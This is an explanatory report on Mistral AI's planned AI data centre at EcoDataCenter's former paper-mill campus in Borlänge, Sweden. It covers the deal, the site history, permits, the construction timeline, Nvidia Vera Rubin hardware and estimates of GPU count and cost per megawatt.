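# Mistral's data centre in Borlänge, Sweden: site, capacity and partners

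## What did Mistral and EcoDataCenter announce?

On 11 February 2026, Mistral AI, a French developer of artificial intelligence models, and EcoDataCenter, a Swedish company, announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden. Mistral will install its computing equipment in a data centre that EcoDataCenter is building on the site of a former paper mill in Borlänge, northwest of Stockholm. The companies expect the data centre to open in 2027.

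Mistral is a Paris-based company founded in 2023. It makes large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells mostly to companies and governments. Mealha (2026) reported in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* that investors valued the company at more than €21 billion in September 2026, nearly double its valuation a year earlier. Many of its models are open, meaning customers can download them and run them on their own machines. According to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most customers run them in their own data centres or cloud environments.

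For its own computing Mistral has relied largely on other companies' data centres. It has used Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and is a customer of the cloud firms CoreWeave and Scaleway, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026), a repost of an article from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. (The dollar sign in that title is a slip. The text gives €1.2 billion, or about $1.42 billion.)

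In June 2025 the company began to change course with Mistral Compute, a cloud service that rents out computing power and runs models for customers. In the launch text, *Mistral Compute*, Mistral AI argued that ownership of AI infrastructure "should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies". According to the timeline on the service's product page, Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first equipment arrived in July 2025 and the first external customers in March 2026, a month after the Borlänge announcement.

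EcoDataCenter designs, builds and operates data centres in Sweden and rents out capacity in them.

### Data centres, colocation and megawatts

A data centre looks much like a distribution warehouse from outside, a comparison Microsoft (2024) uses for its own Swedish sites. It holds thousands of computers in racks, steel frames about the size of a tall cupboard. In an AI data centre, most racks hold GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers use them for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Fast network links connect the racks so that thousands of GPUs can work on one job.

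The rest of the building keeps those racks running. The grid connection brings in power at high voltage, and transformers step it down. Backup equipment supplies power during interruptions. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling system has to remove continuously.

These parts can belong to different companies. Under colocation, an operator provides the building, power and cooling, and a tenant installs its own computers and pays rent. The tenant doesn't have to find land, obtain permits or secure a grid connection, and the operator can spread the cost of doing so over several tenants. Even companies with ample money for construction do this. Analysys Mason's *Hyperscalers are building and leasing high-power data centre campuses* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies own only a fraction of Europe's operational data centres and also lease space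 in other companies' facilities.

The usual measure of a data centre's size is the electrical power it can use at one moment, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Floor area is much less informative for a tenant, because a hall with spare room but too little power cannot run more GPUs.

In *European 1MW rack is on the way in the H-DINI project* (2025), the Swedish research institute RISE put the power consumption of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which it called the most powerful AI rack of the day, at about 120 kilowatts. At that rate, one megawatt can power eight racks of 72 GPUs each, or 576 GPUs, before allowing for storage and other equipment. The ratio will be different at Borlänge, which is to receive a newer generation of chips.

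A figure in megawatts can also refer to either the IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers, or the total power the building draws, including cooling. Announcements often don't specify which. Total power divided by IT load is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The Nordic Investment Bank's project page *EcoDC AB* gives a designed PUE of between 1.15 and 1.3 for new buildings at EcoDataCenter's existing site in Falun. At that level, a building that delivers 1 MW to its computers needs between 1.15 and 1.3 MW in total.

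### The press release

Mistral and EcoDataCenter issued a joint announcement, which EcoDataCenter (2026) published from Stockholm. They describe the €1.2 billion as a "strategic, long-term investment" in Swedish digital infrastructure. Together they plan to open a data centre designed for AI work at the Borlänge site in 2027, though they give no month. It will support both the development and the operation of Mistral's next generation of models, which means Mistral intends to train models there as well as serve them to customers.

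EcoDataCenter "will design, build and operate the underlying infrastructure", with renewable energy and what the release calls advanced cooling. Mistral will "deploy large-scale AI compute" in EcoDataCenter's facilities.

The data centre will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the successors to the Blackwell generation. This would be an upgrade for Mistral Compute, whose product page lists only Blackwell hardware (the GB200, GB300 and B300).

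The release also describes the project as Mistral's first investment in AI infrastructure outside France. Mistral's French infrastructure was also new. NVIDIA reported that the first deployment, of 18,000 GB200 systems, was already running and that Mistral was building a 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. NVIDIA presented both as steps towards 200 MW of computing capacity across Europe by 2027.

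Much of the rest of the announcement concerns European autonomy. The companies promise "a fully European AI stack", meaning that European firms would design, build and operate every layer of the service, with data processed and stored in Europe. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive and co-founder, called the investment "a concrete step toward building independent capabilities in Europe". Peter Michelson, EcoDataCenter's chief executive, described AI as critical infrastructure for the continent's competitiveness and security. "Fully European" can fairly describe the models, the cloud service and the operation of the building, but not the chips, which are the most important component and come from Nvidia, an American company.

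### What Mensch added the same day

Mensch spoke on 11 February at Techarena, a technology conference in Stockholm. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* reported that he put the facility's power at 23 MW, a figure not in the release, "which is quite significant and can actually serve a lot of enterprises". He said Mistral chose Sweden for its access to low-carbon energy.

Most of Mensch's quotes in Tech.eu were about the European market. He thought it "a bit of a trap" to treat AI as something that states own. He argued that American companies can grow quickly because their home market is large, and that European ones can compete only if companies and governments across the continent buy European technology as though they formed a single market. A French company placing its computers in Sweden fits that argument well. The argument also favours buying from Mistral,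 which by then had customers and offices in several European countries.

Mensch also told the Financial Times, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, that Mistral was "diversifying and spreading our capacity across Europe" and offered customers computing "fully independent from U.S. players". The reliance on Nvidia limits this claim too. Microsoft became a customer in July 2026, when a joint release, AAP's *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership*, announced that it would use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity for its own AI development and cloud services. Some of the new European capacity will therefore serve one of the companies to which Mensch had offered an alternative, although the deal does not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft's technology.

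The Swedish investment, about $1.4 billion, was roughly three and a half times Mistral's annualised revenue. In the interview, Mensch put that revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, at more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. He also said that Mistral had easy access to debt and so had no need to list its shares in 2026.

### What the release leaves out

The release gives no figure in megawatts. The only one from the day of the announcement is the 23 MW that Mensch gave at Techarena, and Tech.eu's report does not specify whether he meant IT load or total power. The release also does not give the number of GPUs, the length of the contract between the two companies or the names of any building contractors. Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies had not shared full details.

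The largest gap in the release concerns the money. The release does not explain how the €1.2 billion divides between the building, the GPUs, the electricity and the rent, or over how many years the companies will spend it. It is also unclear whose money it is. The opening sentence names Mistral and EcoDataCenter together as announcing the investment, so the total could include EcoDataCenter's construction costs. Tech.eu and PYMNTS both attributed the whole sum to Mistral. They may be right, since the release calls the project Mistral's first infrastructure investment abroad, but it never states that Mistral will pay all of it.

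The announcement also omits the source of the funds. Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks a month later, in March 2026, but that loan seems to be for its French site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, tied the financing to 13,800 GB300 GPUs there. The loan announcement gave the type and number of chips and named every lender, while the Borlänge release gave only the type of chip.

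In May, VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) described Mistral Compute as a €4 billion investment in data centres in France and Sweden. The €1.2 billion is presumably part of that total, though neither the article nor the release connects the two figures.

### Is Mistral building a data centre or leasing one?

Press reports differ on what Mistral has agreed to do. PYMNTS wrote that the company would invest "to construct new data centers in Sweden". Tech.eu described Mistral as "building new AI data centres", but wrote that EcoDataCenter would design, build and run the infrastructure. A repost of the Data Center Dynamics article has a headline about a deal "to build" a facility, but its first sentence says Mistral "is to lease capacity" from a colocation provider.

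The deal is better described as a lease. Under the release, EcoDataCenter handles design, construction and operation, and the premises are referred to as EcoDataCenter's facilities, which is how colocation normally works. Two industry directories also support this description. Data Center Map records the February announcement as a "Lease", and Baxtel's *EcoDataCenter* lists EcoDataCenter as the building's owner and Mistral as a tenant. They are only weak further evidence, since Baxtel cites no source and either directory may have followed the trade press. The release never uses the word "lease", and the companies did not publish the contract with it.

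Mistral's executives nonetheless talk about building and owning. In September 2026 Mensch said the long-term plan was "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves", Mealha reported. At a company conference in May, Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, mentioned Borlänge and then spoke of the benefits of "owning the hardware layer", according to VentureBeat. These remarks are compatible with a lease if "capacity" and "hardware" mean the computers. A tenant in a colocation building normally chooses, buys and runs its own GPUs, and Lacroix's examples from the French site were of his engineers repairing trays of processors and optical fibres. Mistral worked with a partner on that building too, the French company Eclairion.

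On this reading, Mistral is moving from renting other companies' computers to running its own in a rented building. That gives it control over which chips it uses and who may use them. Mistral still depends on EcoDataCenter to finish the halls on time and keep the power and cooling running.

The release uses both "data centre" and "data centres". Baxtel lists two buildings in the first stage at Borlänge, with Mistral leasing nearly all of their capacity, so both terms can describe the same project. Mistral is one tenant of a larger campus, which EcoDataCenter calls EcoDataCenter 2, and neither term refers to the whole campus. Data Center Dynamics puts the campus's first phase at 250 MW, about eleven times the figure Mensch gave for Mistral's facility.

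## Where is the site, and when will it open?

The campus is in Kvarnsveden, an industrial district about four kilometres north of central Borlänge, in Dalarna county. The Dalälven river runs about 150 metres to the east, past a hydropower station that the energy company Fortum operates. Farmland and houses lie to the north, more houses to the west across the main road, and a primary school to the south-west. This description comes from *Riskutredning Sevesoverksamhet* (2026), a study of accident risks that the Swedish consultancy Briab prepared for EcoDataCenter's latest permit application.

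EcoDataCenter already runs a data centre in nearby Falun. It is around 20 km away according to the article that BeBeez reposted, but 14.16 km according to Data Center Map's *EcoDataCenter Borlänge*, probably because the directory measures in a straight line. The short distance was part of the site's appeal. In EcoDataCenter's announcement of the purchase, Peter Michelson said the company could use the same local partners in both places, and could connect the two sites so that clients could build "some of the world's biggest compute clusters".

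### Twenty hectares, not twenty acres

EcoDataCenter bought about 20 hectares (200,000 square metres) of land in 2024. Some listings mistakenly give the area as 20 acres, which is only about 8 hectares. The same error appears in EcoDataCenter's own English announcement and in Roschier (2024), from the law firm that advised the company on the purchase. Data Center Map uses both units on one page.

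Data Center Dynamics' *EcoDataCenter plans 240MW campus in Borlänge, Sweden* reported the site's area as 20 hectares at the time of the purchase, and EcoDataCenter's current page for the site gives the same area, 200,000 square metres. The plot was a third of the mill's 60 hectares, according to Oladimeji (2025) in *EcoDataCenter Breaks Ground on Borlänge Facility*.

When construction began in September 2025, EcoDataCenter (2025) announced an exclusive agreement to buy more land at the site. Baxtel reports that it is buying about 20 hectares for 200 million Swedish kronor (SEK), which would double the company's holding. Briab puts the extra area at roughly 10 hectares. Both figures may be right, because Briab was describing only the land in the permit application, and EcoDataCenter owns more of the former mill property to the south.

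### The mill, Northvolt and the sale

The Kvarnsveden mill made paper for more than 120 years. Its last owner, the forestry company Stora Enso, ended production in September 2021.

Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, then took over the mill and in February 2023 obtained an environmental permit to manufacture lithium-ion batteries there. It dropped the plan in June 2024, and a court revoked the permit that December. Borlänge municipality then bought the whole site, according to ITPro's *Sweden's biggest data center planned for 2027*. Baxtel reports that Northvolt sold it to a municipal property company, Fastighets AB Hushagen.

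By early September 2024, about three months after Northvolt gave up its plans, the municipality had agreed to sell a third of the land to EcoDataCenter for SEK 400 million, or about $39 million. Data Center Dynamics attributed the price to the municipality. Baxtel dates the purchase to August and most other accounts to September. EcoDataCenter announced that the parties had signed their agreements but still needed the municipal council's approval at a meeting on 10 September, which may explain the difference.

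EcoDataCenter is building its first halls in the northern part of the site, according to Borlänge kommun's *Detaljplan för del av Kvarnsveden 3:392*, a planning document from 2026. The company did not have to wait for new zoning there, because Borlänge had adopted a detailed plan for that part in June 2023, for a Northvolt factory project that later failed. In Sweden, a municipality uses such a plan to decide what an owner may build on a piece of land and how high. The 2023 plan took legal force that October and permits industrial buildings 35 to 45 metres high.

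### What a closed mill offers a builder

A large data centre needs much the same things as a paper mill: a big plot where heavy industry is already permitted, a strong electricity supply, water, and roads that can take trucks. Kvarnsveden already had most of these. According to the municipality, the industrial property is already served by streets, electricity, fibre, district heating, water and sewers. A switchyard and a heating plant stand next to it. A warehouse on the newly acquired land serves as a logistics area for construction, and industrial railway tracks run through the same area.

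The regional grid is also reliable. According to the municipality's planning document, outages over the past ten years totalled 2.78 hours, an average of about 17 minutes a year. The river can provide cooling and the neighbouring hydropower station can supply renewable electricity, both of which EcoDataCenter emphasises in marketing the site.

The company also advertises that "much of the groundwork is already completed". This is probably fair compared with a forest or a field, but the municipality still expects extensive earthworks and changes in ground level across the site. More than a century of industry also polluted the soil, and EcoDataCenter has to clean it up in stages as the campus expands. At each stage the company reviews earlier samples, plans, takes and maps new ones, and then deals with what it finds, in consultation with the county administrative board. In Borlänge kommun's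 *Undersökning av betydande miljöpåverkan* (2026), a screening of the environmental effects of new zoning, the municipality counted this clean-up as a benefit of the project, though it gives the builder extra work before each new hall.

The other drawback is noise at nearby homes. A noise study summarised by the municipality calculated that the fully built campus would produce 44 decibels at the nearest home at night, above the guideline of 40. Most of the noise would come from cooling equipment outside the halls. The study found that roof screens, quieter equipment or a different arrangement of the buildings could bring the level down to 40.

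### The permits

Under Swedish environmental law, a data centre that takes its electricity from the grid needs a permit only for its backup generators, because they burn fuel, and Kvarnsveden will have many of them. EcoDataCenter's local subsidiary therefore applied to the land and environment court in Nacka, near Stockholm, for permission to build and run generators with an associated data centre. Nacka tingsrätt's *Kungörelse* (2025), the court's public notice of 4 March 2025, gave people one month to comment. The court granted the permit on 10 September 2025, and EcoDataCenter announced the start of construction two weeks later.

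The permit allows generators with a combined capacity of 760 MW. This figure measures the energy in the fuel going into the generators, not the size of the campus. Briab assumes about 30 per cent of that energy becomes electricity, which would yield roughly 230 MW of backup power.

A second application, still pending in May 2026, would raise the limit to 2,700 MW of fuel, enough for about 280 generators at around 13 buildings. EcoDataCenter says on its page for the site that "all environmental permits have been approved", which is true of the first buildings but not of this expansion.

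The expansion raises harder questions than the first permit did. EcoDataCenter would store around 8,000 cubic metres of diesel or a renewable substitute on site, along with about 30 tonnes of ammonia for its cooling machines. These quantities would put the site in the lower tier of the Seveso rules, the EU's regime for preventing major chemical accidents. In its *Yttrande över Avgränsnings- och Sevesosamråd* (2026), SMHI, the Swedish weather and water agency, had no further comments on hydrology but reminded EcoDataCenter to use the official flood maps. Briab did so and found the flood risk small, since the site stands about 15 metres above the river.

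Borlänge is also preparing a new detailed plan for a 1.2-hectare strip beside the main road. The current plan limits buildings there to 5 or 10 metres high, and EcoDataCenter has asked for 35 metres so that large halls can extend across the strip.

Baxtel reports that Mistral's computers will go into the first halls. If so, neither decision should affect Mistral, because Briab describes those buildings as part of the existing permit and they stand outside the strip.

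### How far has construction got?

Several halls were under construction by the spring of 2026, but sources differ on the number. Briab reported four in its study, last revised on 12 May. The municipality's planning document, from late May or later, mentions building permits for three halls on which work had begun or was about to begin. The numbers may differ because Briab counted ground preparation for a fourth hall as construction.

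Contracts held by Bravida, an installation company, give a better idea of how far the work had progressed. On 16 April 2026 Bravida announced a contract to install electricity supply, power and lighting in two data centres at Kvarnsveden, with completion expected in mid-2027. On 8 July it announced work on another, this time including cooling systems, which was to start immediately and finish in the first quarter of 2028. Bravida said that it and EcoDataCenter hoped to recruit around 150 people to the site during the autumn, including electricians, pipe fitters and project managers.

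The two announcements together cover three halls, the same number the municipality gave. They do not show how much of each building was standing when Bravida signed. The last firm news of the work dates from the summer of 2026, when the electrical installation in the first two halls was about a year from completion.

The companies have published nothing on the progress of Mistral's own hall, and Bravida's announcements do not name a tenant. The directory Baxtel assigns Mistral nearly all of the first two buildings but gives no source for the allocation. These are presumably the two buildings in Bravida's April contract, since both accounts list two buildings due in 2027 and a third in early 2028.

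### When will it open?

Published dates for Borlänge differ partly because some refer to the first building on the campus, and others to its first phase or the end of a particular contract. Only the joint release from February 2026 gives a date for Mistral's facility itself.

| Who gave the date | When | Date given | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoDataCenter | 2024 | By 2027 | First data centres on the campus ready |
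| EcoDataCenter | September 2025 | Early 2027 | First data centre complete |
| EcoDataCenter and Mistral | February 2026 | 2027 | Mistral's facility open |
| Bravida | April 2026 | Mid-2027 | Electrical installation in two halls complete |
| Bravida, via MFN | July 2026 | First quarter of 2028 | Electrical and cooling installation in another hall complete |
| EcoDataCenter's site page | Undated | By mid-2027 | First phase of the campus complete |

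The sources disagree mainly on whether the site will open in early or mid-2027. Data Center Map also lists early 2027, but its entry is dated 29 September 2025, five days after EcoDataCenter gave the same opening date, so it is probably not an independent estimate. EcoDataCenter may have planned to finish one building early in the year and the rest of the first phase by the middle, or the schedule may have slipped by a few months. Under Bravida's April contract, the electrical work in both halls ends in mid-2027. This favours the later date, because a hall is not ready for a tenant until its power and lighting are finished.

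Mid-2027 is therefore the best available estimate for when EcoDataCenter will finish the first halls. Mistral's computers may start running somewhat later, because a colocation tenant usually brings in its racks once power and cooling are available, then connects and tests them. EcoDataCenter could hand over part of a hall early so that this work overlaps with the end of construction, but neither company has described such an arrangement. An opening in the second half of 2027 would still fit the February release.

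The Borlänge site cannot open in the second quarter of 2026, a much earlier date that has also circulated, because Bravida announced only in April 2026 that it would wire the first two halls, with more than a year of work ahead. That date appears to be for Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris.

### What could delay it?

If the halls are ready in mid-2027, the project could slip by about six months and still meet the release's date of 2027. That margin is reasonable for a building already under construction, but too small for a serious problem with power or equipment.

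Ordinary construction problems are the most likely cause of a short delay. Bravida's April contract covers electricity and lighting but not cooling, so the first halls also depend on other installers finishing on time. Bravida could also run short of workers. Its July contract was to start immediately, so it had three halls to fit out at Kvarnsveden at the same time, and the extra staff it hoped to recruit were not due until the autumn. Polluted soil is less of a threat to Mistral than to later tenants, because EcoDataCenter should have dealt with most of it before starting on the first buildings.

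EcoDataCenter's plans have changed before. In April 2023, according to a news summary on Baxtel, it announced a campus in Östersund, further north, under the name EcoDataCenter 2, with a first phase of 20 MW due in 2026. The company now uses that name for Borlänge, and Briab's 2026 study lists Östersund only as a place where EcoDataCenter has a permit. The company may have decided that Borlänge was the better site, so the change isn't evidence that it builds slowly. A similar change is much less likely now because Borlänge has a named tenant, a permit and halls under construction.

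The site has the old mill's power lines but still needs new grid equipment. Borlänge Energi, the municipal utility, is building two substations next to the halls, according to Baxtel, which gives no completion date. The utility has other work to do at the same time. NIB's *Municipality of Borlänge* (2026) describes a SEK 250 million credit facility towards its water networks and a programme to renew and expand the town's electricity grid between 2025 and 2029. Mistral's share of the campus is small, so it may need only part of the new capacity at first. But a late substation could leave finished halls idle, and this is harder to work around than a late delivery of cables or pumps.

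The February release names Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs but gives no delivery date. Mistral has little use for them at Borlänge until a hall has power and cooling, so deliveries would delay the opening only if they slipped past the middle of 2027. The article reposted by BeBeez notes that Nvidia is an investor in Mistral, which may help the company secure supplies. But Mistral has other projects that need chips, and if it received fewer GPUs than it had ordered, it would have to choose where to put them first. The same article lists a 40 MW cluster with the French cloud firm Scaleway and a 1.4 GW cluster planned around Paris with several investors.

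Mistral could also open the site in stages, with some of the racks running at first and the rest added over the following months. The site would then count as "open in 2027" well before it reached the capacity Mensch described in Stockholm.

### Mistral's record near Paris

The closest precedent for Borlänge is Bruyères-le-Châtel in France, where Mistral fills a building with its own computers and works with a partner on the site. It is hard to establish whether that building opened on time. The firmest dates are for the Mistral Compute service and the site's loan, and they don't include a promised opening date for the building to compare with an actual one.

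Mistral Compute received its first equipment in July 2025 and its first external customers in March 2026, the same month as the loan. Lacroix spoke of repairs at the French site in May, so at least some of the hardware was in place there by then. These dates fit a start in the second quarter of 2026, but they do not establish when the full installation began running.

The most useful figure for Borlänge is the earlier gap of about eight months between Mistral's first equipment and its first outside customers. If Mistral received a hall in mid-2027 and again needed eight months, customers would get access in early 2028, even though the data centre had opened in 2027. Mistral could use the GPUs for its own models in the meantime. The wait should also be shorter this time, because Mistral will be extending a cloud service that already has customers, whereas in 2025 it was setting one up from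 nothing.

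## How much computing will it hold, and does the price fit?

Mistral's share of the Borlänge campus is 23 MW, probably enough for about 6,600 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Figures of 240 to 600 MW refer to EcoDataCenter's whole campus. The €1.2 billion price looks high for 23 MW. Per megawatt, it is about three times the loan Mistral raised for its French site, although part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different things.

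### Is the 23 MW IT load or total power?

The 23-megawatt figure seems to come from Mensch alone, who gave it at Techarena in February. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, which summarises his Financial Times interview from that month, also mentions a 23-megawatt site. In late March, the Financial Times' *Mistral raises $830mn to build Nvidia-powered AI centres in Europe* described a €1.2 billion facility that would provide "23MW of computing power". These reports are probably not independent.

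Neither company has specified whether the 23 MW is IT load or total power, but three clues suggest IT load. The Financial Times described it as "computing power", though the journalist may not have had the distinction in mind. The directory Baxtel lists 24 MW of IT capacity for the first two buildings and puts Mistral's lease at 23 MW of that, but cites no source. Finally, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* (Laurent, 2026) describes the 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in France, as IT power and attributes the figure to Mistral, which probably used the same measure for Borlänge.

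At the PUE of 1.15 to 1.3 designed for Falun, an IT load of 23 MW would require 26 to 30 MW in total. If 23 MW is instead the total, 18 to 20 MW would reach the computers.

### The campus: 240, 250, 360 or 600 MW?

| Who gave the figure | When | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoDataCenter | September 2024 | At least 240 MW | Power capacity of the planned campus |
| Borlänge Energi | September 2024 | Up to 360 MW | Possible total for the site |
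| EcoDataCenter | September 2025 | 250 MW | Power available to the campus at launch |
| EcoDataCenter | September 2025 | Up to 600 MW | Possible later size of the campus |
| Baxtel | 2026 | 24 MW | IT capacity of the first two buildings |

The capacity figures differ mostly because the plans changed. Datacenter Forum's *EcoDataCenter plans New Mega Campus in Sweden* (2024) reported that EcoDataCenter gave the 240 MW figure when it bought the land. Borlänge Energi's announcement put the possible total at 360 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics. When construction began a year later, EcoDataCenter raised the first figure to 250 MW and the possible total to 600 MW. Data Center Map still lists the 2024 figures, although its entry also records Mistral's lease from February 2026.

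The increase from 240 to 250 MW could be rounding, but the increase from 360 to 600 MW is a real change of plan. Extra land probably explains it, since EcoDataCenter announced an agreement to buy more of the site in the same press release. The pending permit application also fits the larger figure. Under Briab's assumptions, the generators in the application would produce about 810 MW of electricity, enough to cover a 600 MW campus with some generators to spare.

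EcoDataCenter wrote that the campus would "have access to" 250 MW at launch, which describes the electricity supply. On Baxtel's figures, the buildings due in 2027 would use about a tenth of that. Mistral's share would be 12 per cent, even at 30 MW with cooling included. None of these figures is a forecast of how much computing will run at Borlänge in 2027.

Baxtel says the 600 MW will be spread over up to nine buildings and eight to ten years, which averages about 67 MW per building if all nine are built. But it lists only 12 MW of IT capacity for each of the first two. To reach 600 MW, the later buildings would have to be much bigger or the first two would have to grow.

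Bravida's contracts suggest that the third hall will be bigger than the first two. Bravida values its electrical work in the first two halls at about SEK 100 million per hall. The contract for the third, which Bravida (2026) announced in July, is worth SEK 650 million. That contract also includes cooling and industrial piping, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the extra work probably wouldn't make it six and a half times as large if the halls were the same size.

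### What is in a Vera Rubin rack?

The name Vera Rubin combines the names of two chips. Rubin is the GPU, and Vera is the general-purpose processor (CPU) that feeds it data. Nvidia's main product for large sites is a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Fast links connect all 72 GPUs so that software can treat them as one large processor.

The rack's GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, according to NVIDIA. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about half a terabyte if each parameter is stored in four bits. One rack could therefore hold many copies of such a model, or one copy with plenty of room for the text users are working on.

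Nvidia also sells the same GPU in smaller servers that hold eight, some of which use conventional processors instead of Vera. The February release mentions only "Vera Rubin GPUs" and doesn't name a product. A tenant that wants to train large models as well as run them is more likely to choose the full rack.

Vera Rubin is hard to compare with the GB300, the chip at Mistral's French site, because Nvidia measures its advertised gains against an older product, the GB200. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per megawatt, and training with a quarter of the GPUs. The tenfold gain comes from one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a particular kind of task.

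The server maker 2CRSi gives a direct comparison with the GB300's GPU in 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*:

| | GB300's GPU (B300) | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit calculations, in petaflops | 15 | 50 |
| Memory | Up to 288 GB | Up to 288 GB |
| Memory speed | About 8 TB per second | Up to 22 TB per second |
| Link to other GPUs | 1.8 TB per second | 3.6 TB per second |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Measured in petaflops, Rubin is 3.3 times as fast. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* gives the same ratio for whole racks in the caption to an Nvidia slide. The new rack's name on the slide, NVL144, appears to be an earlier name for the current NVL72, since their performance matches.

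The ratio may overstate Rubin's improvement. Nvidia labels the 50 petaflops "sparse", which means it assumes the chip can skip some calculations involving zeros. The chip's training figure, which doesn't assume this, is 35 petaflops. If the GB300's 15 petaflops doesn't assume it either, the like-for-like gain is about 2.3 times. A fair range for the improvement per chip is therefore 2.3 to 3.3 times in raw calculating speed, with a similar gain in memory speed and none in memory size.

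Some specifications were also still changing. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists a memory speed of 22 terabytes per second for each GPU and labels all values preliminary. The company's product page lists 19.2 terabytes per second.

Vera Rubin may no longer be Nvidia's newest generation by the time the Borlänge site opens. 2CRSi expects Rubin Ultra, which needs racks of about 600 kilowatts, in 2027.

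### How much power does a rack draw?

The number of GPUs that fit in 23 MW depends mainly on how much power each rack draws. Nvidia's datasheet omits this figure, but companies that build the racks have published their own. 2CRSi puts a Vera Rubin rack at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, compared with 135 to 140 for a GB300 rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240.

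Nvidia's own guidance for builders, the *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, lists a much higher figure of 330 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, drawing on a design guide from August 2026. This figure is the thermal design power, the heat that the cooling must be able to remove, and a rack will normally draw less.

Nvidia expects a lower average. The example site in the same document has 1,536 racks and a load of 240 MW for the computers and their cooling, or about 156 kilowatts per rack. The site relies on what Nvidia calls MaxLPS, a combination of building design and software that manages power across many racks, so the operator doesn't have to reserve the maximum for each one. With MaxLPS, a hall holds 24 groups of racks instead of 18.

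A reasonable middle value is 227 kilowatts, which falls within 2CRSi's range, is close to GIGABYTE's limit, and comes from a manufacturer that has to make the cooling work. At that level a Vera Rubin rack draws about 1.6 times as much power as a GB300 rack and does 2.3 to 3.3 times as many calculations, or 1.4 to 2 times as many per megawatt. That is a useful gain, but far below the tenfold gain Nvidia advertises. Some real tasks will gain more because they also depend on memory speed and the links between chips.

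### How many GPUs fit in 23 MW?

Mistral hasn't published a number, so any figure for Borlänge is an estimate. One way to get there is to scale down the French site, where Mistral has 13,800 GB300 chips and 44 MW:

- 44,000 kilowatts divided by 13,800 chips is about 3.2 kilowatts per chip.
- 23,000 kilowatts divided by 3.2 kilowatts is about 7,200 chips.

The 44 MW probably serves more than those 13,800 chips. They would fill 192 racks and draw 27 MW at 140 kilowatts per rack. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a design for the slightly older GB200, allows 1.2 MW for a group of racks. If the group has eight racks, a common arrangement, that is 2.1 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment, or about 29 MW for 13,800 chips.

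The remaining 15 MW could be spare capacity or power for other computers. Laurent notes that Mistral did not specify what share of the 44 MW the GB300s would take, and Linklaters wrote that the deal "brings" Mistral's powered capacity to 44 MW, which suggests that some was there already. The 15 MW could power some of the 18,000 GB200 systems that Nvidia reported earlier, but not all of them, since those would need about 37 MW.

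The better method starts from the hardware that Borlänge will actually receive:

- If all 23 MW went to racks drawing 227 kilowatts each, there would be room for 101 racks, or about 7,300 GPUs.
- Storage and the central network also need power. In Nvidia's example site they account for about 9 per cent of the load, together with their cooling. Setting aside the same share leaves 21 MW for GPU racks.
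- 21 MW is enough for 92 racks, or about 6,600 GPUs.

This assumes that 23 MW is the IT load. If it is the total, some of that power will go to cooling the building, leaving less for computing. Other published figures for Vera Rubin lead to different results, as the table shows. Every number in the last column is an estimate.

| Basis | Main assumption | GPUs in 23 MW |
|---|---|---|
| French site | 3.2 kW per chip | 7,200 |
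| 227 kW per rack, 9% for storage and network | 23 MW is IT load | 6,600 |
| The same | 23 MW is total power, PUE of 1.15 | 5,800 |
| The same | 23 MW is total power, PUE of 1.3 | 5,100 |
| Supermicro's standard unit | 1,152 GPUs per 5 MW | 5,300 |
| NVIDIA's cabinet maximum | 330 kW per rack, nothing set aside | 5,000 |
| NVIDIA's 100 MW site with MaxLPS | 2.5 kW per GPU | 9,200 |

The French ratio and the preferred estimate are close largely by coincidence. The French figure is probably too high for a GB300, but it is about right for the chip that replaces it, which uses more power.

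The best estimate is about 6,600 GPUs, but anything from 5,000 to 9,000 is possible. Reaching 9,000 would require Mistral and EcoDataCenter to adopt Nvidia's power management and get the results Nvidia advertises. The total would be as low as 5,000 only if they reserved the full design power for every rack, which would leave much of the electricity unused most of the time.

With 6,600 GPUs, Borlänge would have the raw computing power of 15,000 to 22,000 GB300s. That is more than the 13,800 chips near Paris provide, with fewer than half as many GPUs. The largest Vera Rubin orders are much bigger. NVIDIA is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a national system of 27,500 Rubin GPUs, about four times as many as in Borlänge.

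### Does €1.2 billion fit 23 MW?

Dividing €1.2 billion by 23 MW gives about €52 million per megawatt. Laurent puts the loan for the 44 MW French site at €722 million, or about €16 million per megawatt. The Swedish site therefore appears to cost more than three times as much per megawatt.

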